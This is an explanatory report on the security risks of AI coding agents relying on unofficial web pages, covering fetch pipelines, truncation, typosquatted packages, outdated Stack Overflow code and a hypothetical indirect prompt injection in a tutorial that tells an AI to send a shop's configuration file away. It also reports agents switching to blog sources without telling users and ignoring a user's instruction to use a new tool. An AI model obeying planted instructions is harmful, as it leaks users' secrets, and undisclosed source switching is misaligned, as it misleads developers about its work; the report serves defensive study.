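# Security Risks When AI Agents Rely on Unofficial and Outside Sources

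## Agents, their sources, and three ways a page can do harm

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as web search, file editing and a command line to finish a task. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and the agents look things up as a programmer would. The obvious place to look is an official source, meaning one published by the maker of the product it describes, but agents often end up on unofficial sources such as blog posts, forum answers and copied tutorials. Most of these pages are harmless, and many are better written than the official ones. But some are out of date, some are deliberately false, and some contain instructions that an attacker wrote for agents to follow.

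Bad advice on the internet is an old problem, but an agent can act on it directly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contrasts agentic coding with chat assistants, which return text that the user must apply by hand. The user then has a chance to notice that a command looks odd. An agent can read the command and run it with nobody watching, on a machine that holds the user's files and passwords.

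### The loop

A model on its own only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, runs the tools and decides which actions need permission. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, lists the project's files and any command the user could type at the terminal among the things the agent can access.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One user request can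 lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Outside text enters at the appending step. When the tool fetches a web page, the page's text joins the context window, which is everything the model can see when it produces its next output. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a page that the agent fetched on its third call is still there on its fortieth, and usually when the user types the next request. The harness replaces the history with a summary only when the window runs short of room. This can make things worse, because the user's safety instructions may be lost. Anthropic warns that summarising may drop detailed instructions from early in a conversation, which is when people tend to type things like "install nothing without asking me".

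### Who controls the text

An agent's sources fall into three groups, according to who controls them. The user and the operator (the business that built the application on the model) control the request, the standing instructions and, for the most part, the project's own files. The maker of a product controls its official documentation. Everyone else controls the rest of the web.

AI companies already want their models to treat text differently depending on where it came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for model behaviour, ranks instructions by authority, from OpenAI's own rules down through those of the operator and the user. Tool output has no authority unless someone higher up delegates some to it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith name Anthropic, operators and users, but not web page authors, as the main parties whose instructions Claude has to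 weigh.

These rankings separate the user from the web but don't distinguish one web page from another. A payment company's manual and a stranger's blog post both reach the model as tool output, which has no authority to give orders but can be used as information. So a model could follow the *Model Spec* to the letter and still install the wrong software. The user asked for the library, and a blog post that gives the wrong name for it contains a factual error, which rules about authority don't catch.

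### Packages and install commands

Programmers build most software partly out of packages, which are versioned archives of other people's code. They download packages from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI for the Python language or npm for JavaScript, by typing an install command ("pip install" or "npm install") followed by the package's name. All Python developers can download packages from PyPI and publish their own there, according to the *Glossary* of PyPA, the working group that maintains much of Python's packaging software. npm users can also publish packages that anyone can download, according to npm's *About public packages*.

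Each project's name must be unique within its registry, so the install command looks up the project by name. Whoever holds that name supplies the code, which means a one-letter error can fetch a different person's work.

Installing a package can also run its code. By default, pip, Python's standard installer, "involves running arbitrary code from distributions", according to PyPA's *Secure installs*. This is because some packages arrive as source code and must be built using a program written by the package's author. Users can tell pip to accept only ready-built packages, which it only copies into place. npm used to run any installation scripts that came with a package. Version 12 blocks them unless the user explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's July release announcement, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

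That change blocks one route of attack, and only for people who have upgraded. A package's code still runs when a program loads the package, and a coding agent that has just installed a library will normally load it within minutes to test whether its own code runs.

### Why official does not mean safe

Official documentation deserves more trust than a stranger's post because the maker of a product knows it best and has the strongest reason to correct mistakes. It can still be wrong in ordinary ways. For example, the manual may describe version 4 while the registry supplies version 5, or a code example may leave out a security check to keep the code short.

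A page can also be correct and still lead to harm, because attackers sometimes compromise the real product. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a Python library for calling language models, went out under the library's real name. According to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*, a file in the release ran every time Python started, whether or not the program used litellm, and sent cloud credentials to the attacker's server. An agent that had read only litellm's own documentation and copied the package name correctly could still have installed it. GitHub points out that attackers in such cases hope to spread the bad release before anyone notices. Since July, its update service, Dependabot, has waited until a new release is three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. The delay gives people time to catch a malicious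 release, but it doesn't protect against documentation that was wrong from the start.

An adversary can alter official pages too. A user who asks an agent to follow the setup guide on the company wiki has delegated authority to that page, which may have been altered since the user last looked at it. For this situation, OpenAI advises the model to lean towards asking before it takes any potentially costly action.

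### One library, three blog posts

In a hypothetical case, a developer who runs an online shop asks a coding agent to add a payment company's library so the shop can take cards. The official documentation requires a login the agent doesn't have, so it searches the web and finds a blog post with a promising title, an install command and forty lines of example code. Nothing about this situation is unusual. The post could be any of three versions that look the same at a glance.

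In the stale version, the post's author was honest and everything in it worked three years ago. Since then, the payment company has begun to sign the messages it sends to shops after each payment, and it expects shops to check the signature. The code in the post runs without errors and passes the agent's tests, but it doesn't check signatures. It therefore accepts any payment message, so a thief can send a forged one and receive goods without paying.

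In the false version, the author is a criminal. He has registered a package whose name differs from the real library's by one letter, a trick known as typosquatting, and written the post to send readers to it. The package takes payments correctly but also copies the shop's secret keys to his server. Nothing in the post targets AI in particular, and a tired human programmer would fall for it too.

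In the injected version, the tutorial may be correct in every detail, including the package, the code and the signature check. But in one paragraph, perhaps in white type on a white background, the attacker tells any AI system setting up the library to send the shop's configuration file to a certain address to "verify the account". This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in content an agent will read so that the agent follows them instead of its user's. It can work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a model may treat an untrusted instruction as authoritative. The paragraph has nothing to do with payments and could just as well appear on a page about web fonts.

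A defence against one version can be useless against the others. Comparing the post's date with the library's current version would expose the stale post, and checking the package name against the payment company's own website would expose the false one. Neither check would detect the injected post, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss the stale and false posts. An attacker can also combine methods, for example by hiding an instruction in a post that already names the wrong package.

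*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out a rule that would address many of these risks. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, its designers must make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings. But the shop's agent read the post to find out what to install, and under a strict reading of the rule, it could not then run the command it found. A coding agent that learns from the open web and acts on what it learns routinely breaks the rule, so much of the argument about defences is about how much usefulness people will give up.

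### The risk per task

For harm to come of a bad page, the agent has to meet the page, rely on it, and then do something harmful as a result. The risk per task is the product of these chances:

*risk per task = chance of meeting a bad page × chance of relying on it, having met it × chance of acting harmfully, having relied on it*

An agent relies on a stale or false post by believing its content, and on an injected post by treating the hidden paragraph as an instruction. The last factor is below 1 because an install can fail, a reviewer can spot the bad code, or the harness can step in. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs shell commands, while in Auto mode a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky. Undoing the damage afterwards is a weaker safeguard. Anthropic lets users rewind the agent's file edits, but this doesn't reverse other harm, such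 as the theft of a key.

Some invented figures show how the sum behaves. They are not estimates of anything. Say the agent meets a bad page in 2% of tasks, relies on it half the time, and acts harmfully in a fifth of the cases where it has relied on it:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002

That is one task in 500, which most people would probably accept for a single job. But agents do a lot of jobs. If each task is independent of the others, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a harmful action is 0.998 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 14%. The chance of at least one harmful action is the remainder:

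1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 0.86

Twenty developers who each give an agent ten tasks a day would assign 1,000 tasks in a working week. Halving any one of the factors lowers the 86% only to 63%. The risk per task would have to fall about two-hundredfold to get it under 1%.

Real tasks, however, are not independent. Agents with the same question tend to find the same page, and copies of the same model tend to make the same mistake with it. Mistakes also carry over from one task to the next. Claude Code starts each session with a fresh context window, but it also loads notes that the agent saved earlier, so a false claim from a blog post can turn up again weeks later. Mistakes saved in the project itself are the worst. Once the criminal's package is on the shop's list of required software, the next agent finds it among the user's own files and has little reason to doubt it.

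This kind of dependence affects how harmful actions cluster more than how many occur on average. Suppose the 1,000 tasks come in 50 independent batches of 20, and that either every task in a batch goes wrong or none does. The average is still two harmful actions per 1,000 tasks. The chance of any harm falls to about 10%, but each batch that goes wrong produces 20 harmful actions. A company might go months without an incident, conclude that its agents are safe, and then find the same stolen-key package in 20 projects on one morning.

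Attackers also complicate the calculation because they can raise the factors. Someone who writes a false post will aim it at questions that agents often ask and for which official answers are hard to reach, and will make it look like the kind of page that agents trust. The chance that an agent relies on a page therefore has to be measured on bad pages, since a figure taken from web pages in general would probably be too low. A researcher who places a malicious page directly in front of an agent sets the first factor to 1. If the agent then does harm in 30% of trials, that figure combines only the other two factors. The risk in daily use also depends on how often agents come across such a page, which is much harder to measure.

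## How an agent ends up on an unofficial page

The shop's agent in the earlier example went to a blog because the payment company's documentation required a login. Other obstacles can also keep an agent from an official page, and some produce no error. All of these obstacles raise the chance of meeting a bad page, which is the first factor in the risk per task, because an agent that can't read the manual has more reason to read a stranger's post.

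Much of what is known about these failures comes from professional documentation writers. The fullest account is the *Agent-Friendly Documentation Spec* (Carey, 2026), a draft standard by Dachary Carey and community contributors, with 23 checks publishers can run on their own sites. Carey works at the database company MongoDB, according to the podcast episode *Designing Documentation for Agents, Not Just Users* (Behind the Docs, 2026). According to its home page, *Can agents read your documentation?*, the spec grew out of two research articles, *Agent-Friendly Docs* and *Agent Web Fetch Spelunking*, which Carey published in February 2026.

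### From an address to an answer

An agent may get a page's address from the user, from a search, or from its training. Carey observed that agents tend to recall addresses instead of working through a site's table of contents.

Not every tool allows that. Anthropic also sells developers a fetch tool for their own software, which can only fetch addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. The rule is meant to stop a hijacked agent from leaking a secret by writing it into an address and fetching it. But it also means that an agent without an address must search for one, which gives the search engine more influence over what the agent reads.

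Claude Code has its own tool, WebFetch, which takes an address and a question about the page. Mikhail Shilkov inspected the running program and reconstructed its steps in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (Shilkov, 2025), and Anthropic's *Tools reference* confirms the outline. These steps are Claude Code's web fetch pipeline, meaning everything that happens between the request for an address and the text the model sees:

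1. The harness upgrades the address to a secure connection and asks an Anthropic server whether it may fetch from that domain.
2. It downloads the page, up to about 10 MB as of October 2025, and by default keeps the response for 15 minutes in case the agent asks again.
3. If the page arrives as HTML, the code that browsers turn into a laid-out page, the harness converts it to Markdown, which is plain text with simple formatting marks.
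4. It cuts the text to a fixed length. Shilkov put the limit at 100 KB in October 2025, and Carey gave about the same figure in May 2026.
5. A small, fast model reads what remains and answers the question. In October 2025 this was Claude Haiku 3.5, with instructions to use only the page's content and to keep quotations under 125 characters.

The main model, which writes the code and runs the install commands, usually receives only that answer. By December 2026, Anthropic had given the job of reading pages to a separate "web-fetch" subagent for many users. This subagent also runs on a Haiku model by default. Carey reports that, as an exception, Claude Code passes a page's text straight to the main model if the site serves its pages as Markdown and the page is under 100,000 characters.

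Anthropic describes WebFetch as "lossy by design" because the question determines what comes back. Suppose the shop's agent does reach the payment company's manual and asks how to install the library. The small model can answer correctly but leave out the signature check described two paragraphs later. Or the agent might word a question about refunds badly and be told that the page doesn't cover them. Anthropic warns that such an answer may mean only that the question missed the relevant passage. The agent may then look for a blog post about something the official manual explains.

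### Limits on other platforms

How much of a page reaches the agent depends heavily on the tool. Rhyannon Rodriguez tested six platforms for *Platform Comparisons*, a version of which was added to Carey's spec in May 2026. The table gives those results and Carey's figures for Claude Code and the MCP Fetch reference server, all as of May 2026. An MCP server is a program that supplies tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, and many people use one to fetch web pages.

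| Tool | How much page text gets through |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | About 100 KB |
| Claude API web fetch | About 20,700 characters and/or 100 KB, if the developer sets no limit |
| Cursor | From 28 KB to over 240 KB, depending on the download method |
| GitHub Copilot | No fixed limit found, but one of its tools returns only excerpts it ranks as relevant |
| Gemini API | No fixed limit found; at most 20 addresses per request |
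| OpenAI web search | No fixed limit found |
| Windsurf | No fixed limit found at download, but the agent reads long documents in chunks and often skips most of them |
| MCP Fetch reference server | 5,000 characters by default |

Even when a tool has no fixed limit, the model may not see everything. In the Copilot tests, the excerpting tool dropped whole sections and sometimes reassembled the rest in the wrong order. Windsurf's agents often read documents of fewer than about 14 chunks in full, but sampled those of 50 or more only sparsely. The agent's choice of tool can also change the result. Cursor's figures vary so much because its agent may use any of several methods to download the same page, and Rodriguez could not predict which.

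A publisher therefore can't assume that a page that works with one agent will work with the others. A 60,000-character page fits within Claude Code's limit, but an agent using MCP Fetch with the default setting gets only the first 5,000 characters.

### Why the official page doesn't arrive

Carey describes three things that can happen when an agent requests a page behind a login. The server may return an error code, 401 or 403, which means access is denied but gives no information about the product. It may return a login form with code 200, which means success, so the agent tries to extract documentation from the form. Or it may redirect the agent to a sign-in provider, a separate company that handles the login.

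Carey writes that agents can't follow that last kind of redirect because it leads to a different host. This is out of date for Claude Code, and may never have been quite right. Anthropic says that WebFetch returns the new address to the main model, which then makes a second call to fetch it. This doesn't help in the login case, because the second call returns a sign-in page and the agent has no password.

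Pages that rely on JavaScript cause a different problem. On many modern sites, the server sends a nearly empty page and a program that fills in the text when it runs in the reader's browser. Most coding agents download the page without running the program, so they get code 200, the menu and the footer, but none of the documentation. Copilot was the only major agent that Carey had seen use a real browser engine. OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, the manual for another agent platform's tool, tells users to switch to a separate browser tool for such pages and for pages behind a login. A harness that offers a browser can therefore get around the limitation of simple downloading, but it takes longer.

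Moved pages are a problem mainly because agents recall addresses from training data that may be a year or more old. If the old address redirects within the same host, the agent's download program follows automatically and no harm is done. A redirect that depends on JavaScript fails, for the reason just given. Carey considers the worst outcome to be a "page not found" message sent with code 200, because the agent then treats the message as documentation. AI companies make these mistakes too. Carey's survey includes an old Anthropic address that redirected to a missing page.

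Some sites also block bots. Publishers can list unwanted AI crawlers in robots.txt, a file of requests that compliant bots follow, but Carey points out that the usual entries name crawlers that collect training data. Blocking ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, doesn't block Claude Code. A site can also refuse visitors based on their user agent, a label sent with each request. In the data Carey used, from the monitoring company Checkly, Claude Code sent the label of a generic download library and Cursor sent that of an ordinary Chrome browser. Anthropic's current documentation gives Claude Code a label beginning "Claude-User". This identifies the agent more accurately than a generic label but also makes it easier to block, so a site that wants no AI visitors can now refuse Claude Code and still admit Cursor.

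### What a cut leaves behind

Truncation, the cutting of text to length, does the most damage to long files, and some publishers have made very long files specifically for agents. An llms.txt is a text file on a website that lists or summarises its content for AI systems. It is supposed to work like a map, and Carey found that agents which had one navigated a site far better. MongoDB's llms.txt for its documentation was 4.56 MB in Carey's 2026 survey, with 21,891 links covering every version of every product. Read through Claude Code's limit, the visible share is:

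100 KB ÷ 4,560 KB ≈ 0.022

The agent sees roughly 2% of the file. If the links are about equally long, that is some 480 of them, all from the top of the list. With MCP Fetch's default of 5,000 characters the share falls to about 0.1%, or 24 links. An agent looking for a page further down will find no entry for it and may reasonably conclude that MongoDB has never written one. MongoDB also had a second llms.txt at the root of its site, only 1.5 KB long with six links, so an agent's luck depended on which file it opened. (The example is a fairly candid one for Carey to choose, given who employs her.)

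Ordinary pages can have the same problem. On one page that Carey examined, 441,000 characters of styling code remained after conversion and came before the first paragraph. An agent with a 100 KB limit would see only styling code. Tabs can also make the converted text much longer than the page appears. A tutorial that gives the same steps in 11 programming languages looks short to a human reader, who sees one tab at a time, but the converted text contains all 11 in a row. An agent may see only the first one to three, so asking for the Python version won't help if it comes ninth.

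Carey defines truncation as silent, meaning that the agent gets no sign that text is missing, but Shilkov found that Claude Code adds a warning when it cuts a page. The two accounts may be compatible. If the warning goes into the text that the small model reads, it reaches the main model only if the small model's output mentions it.

Asking an agent isn't a reliable way to find out whether it is missing content. Rodriguez found that agents only sometimes acknowledged missing content and sometimes gave the wrong cause. In one test through Claude's API, the model attributed the gap to JavaScript, but the tool had hit a character limit. Windsurf's agents often reported reading a document in full, then failed to write it out when asked.

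This also affects how far to trust the published limits for Claude Code. According to *Methodology*, from the same testing project, Carey measured them by asking Claude Code in a chat what it had received, so two models had interpreted the page before she saw any result. Shilkov found the same 100 KB limit by inspecting the program, so that figure is fairly reliable.

### Memory or someone else's page

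Carey says that when the official page fails, the agent may fall back on what it learned in training or leave the site to look for secondary sources such as blogs and articles.

These fallbacks carry different risks. What a model remembers may be outdated or wrong, but an attacker who publishes a page today can get it into today's search results and not into a model that has already finished training. Of the three blog posts in the payment example, the stale one could reach the agent by either route, since the model may have read it in training. A false or injected post published last week can reach the agent only through the web.

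The agent's fallback probably depends on how the official page failed. Carey notes that an agent that gets a clear error knows to try something else. Its next step may well be a search. After a silent failure, the agent has less reason to search because it seems to have the page already. Carey describes agents that received an empty JavaScript page and then either produced nonsense from the menu text or filled in the answer from training. The answer can look as if it came from the official documentation when none of it did. Ping Identity, which makes login software, similarly reports that agents that can't use a manual give up and invent the product's interface.

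Carey also found that when a project's documentation site failed, the agent could almost always get the raw text files from GitHub, where many projects keep their code and documentation. She calls this the most reliable access pattern she saw. The source is still official if the files come from the maker's own account. But anyone can copy a public project, edit the copy and publish it under another account, so the agent has to check whose copy it is reading.

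An agent can end up on the open web even when nothing has failed. dbt, a widely used tool for preparing data, had public, well-kept documentation with an llms.txt and a Markdown version of every page. dbt Labs, the company behind it, also offered an MCP server with eight sets of tools for agents, but by its own account none of them connected directly to the live documentation by default. Agents that used the server had to rely on web search and training data instead.

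### How search picks the substitute

An agent that searches the web chooses from a short list ranked by someone else's software. In Claude Code, Anthropic's search service runs up to eight searches for each call and returns only titles and addresses. Users can't change the service's ranking, but they can connect a different search tool. The agent then picks a promising title and sends its address through the fetch pipeline.

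So the agent chooses a page knowing very little about it. If it knows the payment company's domain, it can tell from the address whether a page is on that domain, but it usually can't tell how old the page is. Shilkov found in October 2025 that Anthropic's search service supplied the date of each page's last update and that Claude Code discarded it. The agent could still learn the date by fetching the page, but the small model returns only what the agent's question calls for, and an agent that asks how to install a library may not ask for the date. The outdated post in the payment example could therefore get through both the search and the fetch, even though the information needed to catch it was available at each step.

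The wording of the search also affects which pages an agent finds. Rodriguez found that OpenAI's web search added dates from the model's training period to its internal queries, even though the tests took place in 2026. A query containing an old year tends to return pages from that year, and the user doesn't see the query.

A login wall can also lower the official site's search ranking. Search engine crawlers normally have no password either, so they can't index the text behind the wall, and most results for a detailed question will come from people who have written about the product elsewhere. Claude can restrict a search to chosen domains, but restricting it to the payment company's site would only lead the agent back to the login form.

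An agent is more likely to use a page that is easy to find and download, whether or not it is trustworthy, and this favours attackers. A company may have good reasons to put its manual behind a login, build it with JavaScript or block bots, even though these make the manual harder for agents to read. An attacker who wants agents to read a page can make it easy to find and publish it as short plain text that any tool can fetch.

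### Whether the user finds out

Switching to an unofficial source is more dangerous when the agent doesn't tell the user. Carey warns that an agent may turn to blog posts "without disclosing to the human user" that it used sources which someone should verify. In the payment example, the agent might report that it has installed the library and that the tests pass. Both statements could be true, but the developer would still assume that the install command came from the payment company.

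Claude Code gives users ways to notice when the agent is reading an unofficial page. According to Anthropic, in Manual mode it asks permission before it fetches from a new domain, unless the domain is on a built-in list of approved documentation sites. The user therefore sees a prompt before the agent reads an unknown blog. But Anthropic now starts terminal and VS Code sessions in Auto mode by default, which usually leaves that decision to the classifier. The user can still press Ctrl+O in the terminal to see what the agent asked about a page and what answer it received. This works well for someone who already suspects a problem, but a developer who hands out ten tasks a day is unlikely to check every fetch.

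Citations would help, but they aren't guaranteed. Anthropic's web search tool for developers always includes them, but its web fetch tool does so only if the developer turns them on.

A small change to Claude Code shows that a harness can at least be used to instruct an agent to tell the user when its search was limited. Claude Code limits the number of searches an agent can make, to 200 per session by default in the terminal. According to Anthropic's documentation in September 2026, an agent that reached the limit received a notice to continue with the information it had, and the user didn't see the notice. By December, the documentation described a notice that also instructs the agent to say in its answer that it reached the limit. A similar instruction could apply whenever an official page fails and the agent turns to another source. But it would depend on the agent noticing the failure,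 so it wouldn't help much with login forms and empty pages that are returned as successful responses.

### How often it happens

Practitioners have observed and documented the fallback, but how often it happens is unknown. Carey writes that an agent "may" switch sources and gives no percentage. Several of the other accounts come from companies with something to sell. For example, Mintlify, which hosts documentation, warns in its training course that moved and unreadable pages cause silent failures, and says its own hosting avoids the JavaScript problem. The warning agrees with Carey's observations despite Mintlify's commercial interest, but it doesn't show how often agents switch sources.

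A benchmark from the same company comes closest to providing one. Shah tested Claude Code and Codex on 20 documentation sites in four page formats, with five questions per site and three runs per question in each format, for a total of 2,400 runs. The agents reached the documentation through a local proxy, a program that relays requests, so the testers could observe every fetch. Shah wanted to know which format suits agents best, so the benchmark does not compare official with unofficial sources.

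The same equipment could answer the other question. A tester could put a login wall in front of the documentation in half of the runs, count how often the agents went to other people's sites, and check whether their final messages mentioned it. The results would help to fill in the first factor of the risk per task. For an agent that tries the official page first, that factor breaks down roughly as follows:

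*chance of meeting a bad page ≈ chance that the official page fails × chance that the agent then turns to an outside page × chance that the outside page is bad*

Publishers have the most control over the first term and model developers over the second. The formula leaves out agents that go to a blog first or that read the official page and then look for a second opinion, so the true figure is higher, though nobody has measured by how much.

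## Outdated and mistaken guidance

Outside pages can do harm even when no attacker is involved. Some, like the stale post in the payment example, were correct when written but are now out of date. Others were written in good faith but were wrong from the start. An agent that follows either kind produces flawed code.

### How an honest page produces a flaw

*An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) divides outdated answers on the programming question-and-answer site into invalid ones, which no longer work, and legacy ones, which still work but that something better has replaced. Legacy answers are more worrying for security. An agent that runs an invalid command gets an error and looks elsewhere, whereas legacy code runs and passes the tests even if it has a weakness that the newer method fixes.

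*Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) traces a Stack Overflow answer posted in January 2013. Its code opened files or similar resources in two places without releasing them, and it also failed to free some memory. The code stayed unchanged for more than seven years, until an edit on 4 July 2020 fixed both unreleased resources but not the memory leak. Both versions would look fine to someone who tried them once. But an operating system limits how many files each program can hold open, so a server that runs the 2013 code on every request will eventually reach the limit and stop working. An attacker can make this happen faster by sending a flood of requests.

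Defaults can cause similar trouble. AES, a standard encryption method, works on blocks of 16 bytes and needs a mode, which is a rule for handling successive blocks. Java code that asks only for "AES" gets a mode called ECB, as Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) point out in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*. ECB encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks stay identical and an outsider can see where the data repeats. Fischer and colleagues rate ECB as insecure and another mode, GCM, as secure. They found the same ECB snippet in 18,000 Android apps. A simple test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the code encrypts and decrypts text correctly. This advice was wrong from the start, since cryptographers knew about ECB's weakness long before Android existed.

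A tutorial can also name a particular version of a package. If someone has since found a security hole in that version, an agent that copies the install command installs the hole too, even though the maker may have fixed it years ago. (Attackers sometimes put old version numbers in setup files on purpose.)

### Evidence from human programmers

Researchers studied bad programming advice well before coding agents existed. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, first published as *You Get Where You're Looking for*, in which 54 people, mostly students, attempted four Android programming tasks. Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. In one task, the app had to connect to a server whose security certificate carried the wrong name, and an easy but insecure solution was to accept any certificate.

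The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first could use only the official Android documentation, the second only Stack Overflow, the third only two books, and the fourth any website as well as the books. Every source contained secure answers.

| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure among these |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Two books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
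| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |

The official-documentation group completed 40% of its tasks and the Stack Overflow group 67%, but each group produced 18 solutions that were secure and worked. The difference came entirely from solutions that worked but were insecure, of which the Stack Overflow group produced 17 and the official-documentation group 3. The sample is small, but the security difference between these two groups was statistically significant.

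The free-choice group is the closest match to an agent with a search tool. Everyone in it opened the official documentation, and official pages made up at least half of what each person read. But as the time limit approached, they often pasted in code from Stack Overflow, and their results resembled the Stack Overflow group's more than the official group's. So an agent whose log includes a visit to the official manual may still have taken its code from elsewhere.

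Some participants knew the code they pasted was unsafe. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used it anyway. Others got no warning. Of the 41 relevant Stack Overflow threads that participants opened, 20 had code ready to paste, and 10 of those had only insecure code. Only 3 of those 10 discussed the security implications.

Fischer and colleagues looked for the same problem in finished software. They collected security-related Android code from Stack Overflow, labelled it with a machine-learning classifier, and searched for copies in 1.3 million free apps. About 30% of the snippets were insecure. They found copied snippets in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps had at least one insecure snippet.

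A single snippet accounts for most of the 97.9%, so the figure doesn't describe Stack Overflow in general. This code accepts a server's certificate without checking it, which lets an attacker on the same network impersonate the server. Fischer and colleagues found it in 180,388 apps, and found all the other insecure snippets combined in 43,941. Commenters on the site had warned about it, to little effect. The matches don't prove that the developers copied the code from Stack Overflow, since it could have reached both the apps and the site from somewhere else.

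Search engines may help spread such mistakes. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure encryption code from Stack Overflow appears among Google's top results and gets more clicks than secure code.

### Old answers and old copies

Zhang and colleagues looked for outdated Stack Overflow answers by searching comments for words such as "deprecated" or "obsolete". They found 52,177 answers, though a sample they checked by hand suggests that about a quarter were false alarms. In 58.4% of cases, the comment came within 24 hours of the answer, which suggests that the answer was already outdated when posted. Only 20.5% of the outdated answers were ever updated.

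The 58.4% figure may be too high for outdated answers overall, because a new answer gets attention from the person who asked and others working on the same question, while an answer that goes out of date in its sixth year may have no one left to report it. Still, the figure shows that a page's date is a weak check on whether its advice is current. A post from last month can recommend a function that its maker retired five years ago.

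Corrections to an answer rarely reach people who have already copied it. *Outdated code snippets from Stack Overflow jeopardise software security* (Koltermann, 2024) reports on a study by Jallow and colleagues of about 11,500 GitHub projects. Half of the snippets copied from Stack Overflow were outdated, and the researchers found no evidence that developers had carried over later fixes. An agent working on one of these projects will find the old code among the user's own files.

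These studies are getting old. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies of Stack Overflow with data from 2022, and four gave significantly different results. Among the Python questions in one study, the share with at least one insecure answer had fallen from 18.1% to 4.9%. In another, the share of C and C++ contributors who had posted flawed code had risen from 7.5% to 17.0%. The repeat of Fischer and colleagues' study confirmed its findings on encryption code. So it would be a mistake to apply the older percentages to today's web, but there is little reason to doubt that people copy insecure code and seldom go back to fix it.

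### Stale memory and stale retrieval

An agent can get outdated advice from its model's training or from a page it fetches while working. These problems would usually be called stale memory and stale retrieval, and they need separate treatment because fixing one can cause the other.

Looking something up corrects outdated knowledge if the source is current. An agent relying on its training might use the original version of the 2013 code, for example, while one that opened the answer today would see the corrected version. But a page is only as current as its last revision, which may predate the end of the model's training. An agent whose model was trained in 2026 may do worse by following a tutorial from 2022 than if it had never searched.

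A model's memory can also be more out of date than its training cutoff suggests. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes tests of a new command-line tool for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product. The agent ignored the new tool and used the older one from memory. When the testers told it to use the new tool, it treated the instruction as imprecise and went back to the old one. Microsoft attributes this to the model's training on a decade of tutorials for the old tool and only a few months of material about its replacement. The new tool's generic name made the problem worse, because the model took it as a description of the old tool.

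Microsoft recommends giving the agent an instruction file that states the current command and explicitly forbids the old one. Microsoft doesn't say how many runs its account is based on, and using the old SharePoint tool isn't a security flaw. But Microsoft says changes in login methods cause the same problem, and using an outdated login method could be dangerous.

A post on MLOps Community, a site for machine-learning engineers, gives practical examples of stale retrieval. In one, a search about a Google cloud service returned documentation from 2022 that Google had since rewritten. The agent summarises such pages correctly, so its answer looks fine. The author typically discovers the problem a few turns later, when the code doesn't compile. Legacy advice is harder to catch because it still compiles. The author's remedy is to keep a short list of official addresses in each project, with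 the date someone last verified each one.

### Old versions that agents remember

Models also recommend old packages from memory. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, sent 439,138 prompts to four GPT and Llama models. All four recommended some components that were outdated or had known vulnerabilities. Some recommended components had old addresses that now redirect to new ones, which may let an attacker take over the old address and supply different code. However, the models were answering questions without the tools an agent could use to check their recommendations.

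Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested agents that had such tools. They wrote 60 tasks around popular packages, ten for each of six package systems. Each task asked for a feature without naming a package, so the agent had to choose one and declare it in the manifest, which lists the packages a project needs. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each did every task three times. Sharma and colleagues counted a declaration as stale if it ruled out the package's latest release, and excluded runs in which the agent didn't declare the expected package.

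| Package system | Opus 5.5, stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs such as tests, dominates the totals. Without it, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. GitHub Actions has no install command that finds the latest version, so both agents typed version numbers from memory. For example, they asked for version 4 of a common component when version 7.0.1 was current.

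The agents mostly installed npm and PyPI packages with commands that fetch the latest release from the registry, so they didn't need to remember a version. The low rates for npm and PyPI therefore don't show that the models remember these packages better. The Maven results also depended on whether the agent looked up the version. Opus checked the official package repository in 24 of its 30 runs and DeepSeek in only 14.

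Looking up the latest version did not always help. Twice, DeepSeek got an old version number from an authoritative-looking Maven search service whose index was out of date. In another run, it found that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but still chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

An outdated version may have no known vulnerabilities, and Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the versions had any. They cite an earlier finding that systems with outdated packages are four times as likely to have security issues, but people who neglect updates may also neglect other things that affect security. Some old versions were the right choice. In a task that required Java 7 compatibility, both agents usually picked an old release of the Kotlin language because newer ones wouldn't work.

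### How YUL blocks a stale version

YUL, the tool that Sharma and colleagues built, works through a hook, which is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point in the agent's loop:

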